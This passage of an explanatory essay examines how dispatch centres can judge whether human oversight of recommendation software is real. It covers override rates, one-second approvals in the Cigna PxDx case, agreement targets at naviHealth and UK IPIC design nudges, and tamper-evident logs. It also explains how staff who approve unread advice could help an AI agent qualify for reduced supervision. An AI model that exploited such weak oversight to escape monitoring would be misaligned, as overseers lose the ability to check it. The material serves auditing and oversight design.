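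| What the centre counts as an override | Count | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any difference between the recommendation and the final record | 105 of 1,000 | 10.5% |
| Any change to a recommendation that a dispatcher answered | 60 of 600 | 10% |
| A changed priority or vehicle, among recommendations answered | 24 of 600 | 4% |
| A changed priority or vehicle, among all recommendations | 24 of 1,000 | 2.4% |

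The operator could truthfully publish any of these figures. The 4% best describes how dispatchers respond to advice, but it leaves out the 250 recommendations that took effect without a human decision. The centre should report those separately instead of counting them as agreement.

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* would have a centre decide in advance what happens when nobody responds, such as passing the case to another approver or using a safe default. Shahid and colleagues also distinguish silence from a deliberate refusal to decide. A dispatcher who presses "unsure, ask the nurse" has exercised judgement, unlike one who is on another call when the ten seconds run out.

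In 150 cases, the recommendation came too late for the dispatcher to see it before deciding. Those decisions differed from the advice 30% of the time, compared with 4% when dispatchers answered the recommendation. But the late cases weren't chosen at random. They may be the calls on which dispatchers felt sure enough to act at once, so the gap is worth checking with a test that hides recommendations on randomly chosen calls.

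When software updates its advice during a call, the override rate also depends on whether it is calculated per call or per recommendation. If the software gives six successive priorities on each of 100 calls, and dispatchers overrule the last one on ten calls, the override rate is 10% per call but only 1.7% per recommendation. The rate per call is the better measure, because dispatchers accept or overrule only the last recommendation.

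Some overrides never appear in the log. A call-taker can deliberately influence the recommendation through what she enters, as Spanish police officers can with the VioGén questionnaire. A dispatcher can accept ambulance 12 on the screen and tell ambulance 7 over the radio to go instead. In both cases the log shows agreement, although a person overruled the system. An auditor can find the first kind of workaround if the log keeps every change to the inputs. The auditor can find the second by comparing the log with radio recordings and the vehicles' movements.

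According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing its output. That is right in the long run, but a short log without overrides can't prove that an operator isn't reviewing. Suppose a dispatcher handles 200 recommendations a month, 1% of them are wrong, and she overrides 80% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. She would still record no overrides in about one month in five. A whole year without an override would be strong evidence that she wasn't reviewing the recommendations.

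### What 1.2 seconds can prove

Decision times have provided striking evidence of rubber-stamping. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PxDx software flagged claims where the diagnosis didn't match the test or treatment. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

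The 300,000 denials took about 100 hours in total, an average of about 1.2 seconds each. Some of the reviews could still have been careful, but not many. If a proper review takes five minutes, at most one claim in 250 could have received one, even if the doctors spent no time on the others.

Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and described PxDx as a way to speed up payments for relatively low-cost procedures. In a fuller statement, Cigna said the software used no AI and only matched codes for about 50 tests and procedures that patients had already received. It automatically paid 94% of the claims, and medical directors reviewed those whose codes didn't match. Doctors who had submitted the wrong code could correct it and be paid.

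This is a reasonable case for automating cheap and reversible decisions. But the statement contains no rebuttal of the 1.2-second figure and no explanation of what a doctor could review in that time. The 94% doesn't help either, because it covers the claims that no doctor needed to see.

In 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over Cigna's use of PxDx go ahead because the company's own rules required a doctor to evaluate whether care was needed (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). On 30 October 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent three million people (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

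A one-second approval is much weaker evidence of a decision made without review in dispatch than at Cigna, where doctors had to open a file to learn anything about the patient. A call-taker may have been talking to the caller for 90 seconds before a recommendation appears. If it matches the priority she already had in mind, one second is long enough to confirm it. A one-second approval is more worrying from a colleague who assigns ambulances and never heard the call, since reading even 40 words of notes takes about ten seconds.

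Long decision times can also mislead, because a dispatcher may leave a recommendation on the screen for two minutes while she handles another call, then approve it without reading it. If the phone system's clock runs five seconds ahead of the dispatch software's, the log may also put a dispatcher's decision before the evidence she based it on.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the typical review time with the time available. If a competent reviewer would need longer than that, the system should treat the action as automated, within set limits, instead of queuing it for approval. A dispatch centre could also work out the minimum time for each check and count the approvals that were faster. If a dispatcher who hasn't heard the call approves an action after two seconds without opening the notes, the log shows that she relied on the software. If she opened the notes a minute earlier, the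 two seconds are weak evidence of this, because she may have read them then.

Once dispatchers know that the centre measures approval time, they can also wait before they click. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore lists approval time as only one item of evidence, along with edit and rejection rates, what the screen displayed, and the quality of sampled reviews. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) similarly recommends that reviewers read individual cases, because a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. In a dispatch centre, this means listening to the recording of a quick approval and judging whether the dispatcher had already heard enough.

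### Targets, reasons and penalties

The override rate is almost worthless as evidence when staff have a target for agreeing with the algorithm. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home. The news site STAT reported, in its summary for the Online Journalism Awards, that the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who didn't follow the predictions closely risked dismissal.

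For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average, an employee who gave one patient an extra day would have to take a day from another patient. Under that kind of pressure, we can't tell from near-perfect agreement whether the staff thought the predictions were right.

*Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al* (2023), the complaint in a lawsuit by patients' families, alleges that the company set such targets to limit employees' discretion. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predictions were "estimates only" and that the company didn't use the algorithm to make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna are defending lawsuits over automated denials, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.

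The UnitedHealth case also shows how an outcome field can mislead. About 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, and this figure is often quoted as the algorithm's error rate. But only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and those with strong cases were presumably more likely to do so. A dispatch centre that recorded outcomes only after complaints would have the same problem, so it should also follow up a random sample of calls.

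Requiring a minimum number of overrides each month distorts the figures in the other direction. A dispatcher who is two overrides short can make them up by swapping one nearby ambulance for another, which does no harm or good. An auditor might spot this in the log, because the overrides would cluster at the end of the month and rarely change a call's priority.

Managers can also affect the override rate by making one answer more work than the other. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends what immigration staff should consider doing next in a case. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes the campaign group's August 2025 complaint about the tool. Caseworkers have to give a reason when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, and they get longer to reconsider a rejection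 than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that these "design nudges" discourage proper scrutiny.

A year earlier, in a dispute over access to documents, the Home Office had said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones (ICO, *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice*, 2024). It added that accepting a recommendation triggers no action until someone enters it in another system. Both accounts could be true, since staff may be free to reject a recommendation and still find it easier to accept.

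Such a rule also leaves an auditor with explanations for all the rejections but none for the acceptances, which is where any rubber-stamping would be.

Alaska Airlines' route-shortening software, Flyways, also asks for a reason only when a dispatcher dismisses a suggestion. Kwon gives two examples of such reasons, bad weather and a route too close to somewhere the aircraft shouldn't be. Having to give a reason doesn't seem to have deterred dispatchers from rejecting suggestions, since they turned down about two-thirds of them in the airline's trial. Unlike someone in a dispatch room, though, an airline dispatcher is already planning her own route and has no caller waiting.

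Both of those reasons are useful because someone can check them against the forecast or a map. An emergency centre's menu should likewise offer facts, such as "road closed" or "new symptom". If it includes "professional judgement", many dispatchers will choose that every time.

Asking dispatchers to explain some approvals as well as overrides would even out the effort between the two. Suppose a dispatcher handles 50 recommendations in a shift, overrides 5% of them, and needs eight seconds to pick a reason. Explaining every decision would take almost seven minutes. Explaining every override and a random tenth of approvals would take about one minute, and she could do it after the call. Her reasons may be partly hindsight by then, but they would cover both approvals and overrides.

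Supervisors can penalise overrides without any written rule, or require staff to get approval for them, as in Allegheny County. The effect may be visible if a centre records the choices dispatchers make before they see the software's advice. Suppose that, on similar calls, dispatchers abandon 20% of the choices that conflict with the advice under one supervisor and 60% under another. The difference is probably due more to the supervisors than to the software.

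### When overrides become training data

Flyways learns from the suggestions that dispatchers accept and reject. Its maker, Airspace Intelligence, filters out some of those decisions so that the software doesn't simply copy people's habits, according to Kwon.

Emergency dispatch software would need a similar precaution. Suppose dispatchers at one centre avoid a bridge because it used to be slow, although the city widened it last year. They keep rejecting ambulances from the far side, and the software learns to stop proposing them. The override rate falls, so the software appears to have improved, but some patients wait longer.

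Approvals can do more damage to the training data than overrides because there are many more of them. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and dispatchers correct only five, the other 45 go into the training data as examples of good advice. Shahid and colleagues warn against treating overrides as ground truth, since reviewers may be rushed, biased or inconsistent. The warning applies at least as much to approvals. As far as it can, a centre should train and test the software on what crews and hospitals found, and it should keep some calls out of the training data so that the test is independent.

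A low override rate can also lead to less supervision of the software. Shahid and colleagues describe three stages for an AI agent. At first the system only records its output, then people review everything it delivers, and finally they may review only a sample. Their example of a rule for moving to the next stage requires an override rate below a set maximum, no critical incidents and a person's sign-off. Even with the other two requirements, staff who approve everything unread would help the agent qualify for less supervision by keeping the override rate low. A centre that adopted such a rule should also require staff to catch a minimum share of seeded errors.

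### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require logs for high-risk dispatch software once its postponed duties apply. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. These records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result.

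The Act doesn't specify which fields a dispatch log must contain. A supplier could arguably comply by logging inputs, recommendations and faults, even if the dispatcher's decision was stored in a separate system and nobody recorded her reason or workload. The human-oversight duties give a dispatch centre grounds to ask for more, but the centre would be wise to list the fields in the purchase contract.

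Articles 19 and 26 require the supplier and the centre to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is too short to collect many rare errors. A centre with 1,000 recommendations a month would log 6,000, and if 1% were wrong, about 60 would be errors. Even if dispatchers caught all 60, that would barely support a claim that they miss fewer than 5% of errors, and there would be too few errors to compare results before and after an update.

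The log contains health details and a record of each employee's working night, so a dispatch centre should not keep all of it indefinitely. European data-protection law allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it. Privacy International complains that the Home Office may keep some IPIC data for at least five years after deleting the rest. A dispatch centre could remove names, addresses and recordings once reviewers have judged the outcome, and keep the rest for longer.

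### Who should hold the log

The centre needs the log to run its service, and the supplier needs parts of it to fix faults, but both may benefit from figures that make human control look strong. Kwon reports that the head of Airspace Intelligence saw no need for extra oversight from the aviation regulator because people stay in the loop and the software only assists an existing process. He may be right about flight planning, but when a company makes this argument, others should be able to check it too.

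A log can be designed to reveal alterations. In the protocol that Shahid and colleagues describe, each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so an old entry that has been changed no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. Whoever runs the log could still show different versions to different people. For centres worried about this, Shahid and colleagues recommend storing the fingerprints with an outside service under separate control. A dispatch centre could do this every night without sending out any patient data.

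That would protect the entries but couldn't make them complete or truthful. Instructions given over the radio would still be missing, and Shahid and colleagues accept that their protocol can't stop a person from approving something she hasn't read. An outside auditor therefore needs access to call recordings, vehicle positions and the original inputs. The auditor should also choose which cases to examine, because the centre could leave out nights that went badly.

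Full public access to the log would be hard to justify. In the IPIC dispute, the ICO let the Home Office withhold details that could help people avoid immigration enforcement, but ICO staff read the withheld material. A dispatch centre could similarly argue that callers might learn which words bring an ambulance fastest. That argument hardly applies to monthly counts of overrides, timeouts and seeded errors caught, which the centre should publish.

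A centre can use a log of every click to test whether its oversight works, but managers can use the same data to rank dispatchers by speed. ProPublica reports that Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. The AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work, but that doesn't by itself restrict what managers do with the log.

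A centre could give auditors code numbers instead of dispatchers' names, and agree with staff not to use the timing data for discipline. Code numbers offer little protection where one person works each night shift, because everyone knows who was on duty. The agreement would matter more there, and it would need an exception for serious misconduct. Without the agreement, dispatchers have good reason to open every page, wait ten seconds and approve. The log would then look excellent, but auditors couldn't use it to assess their judgement.
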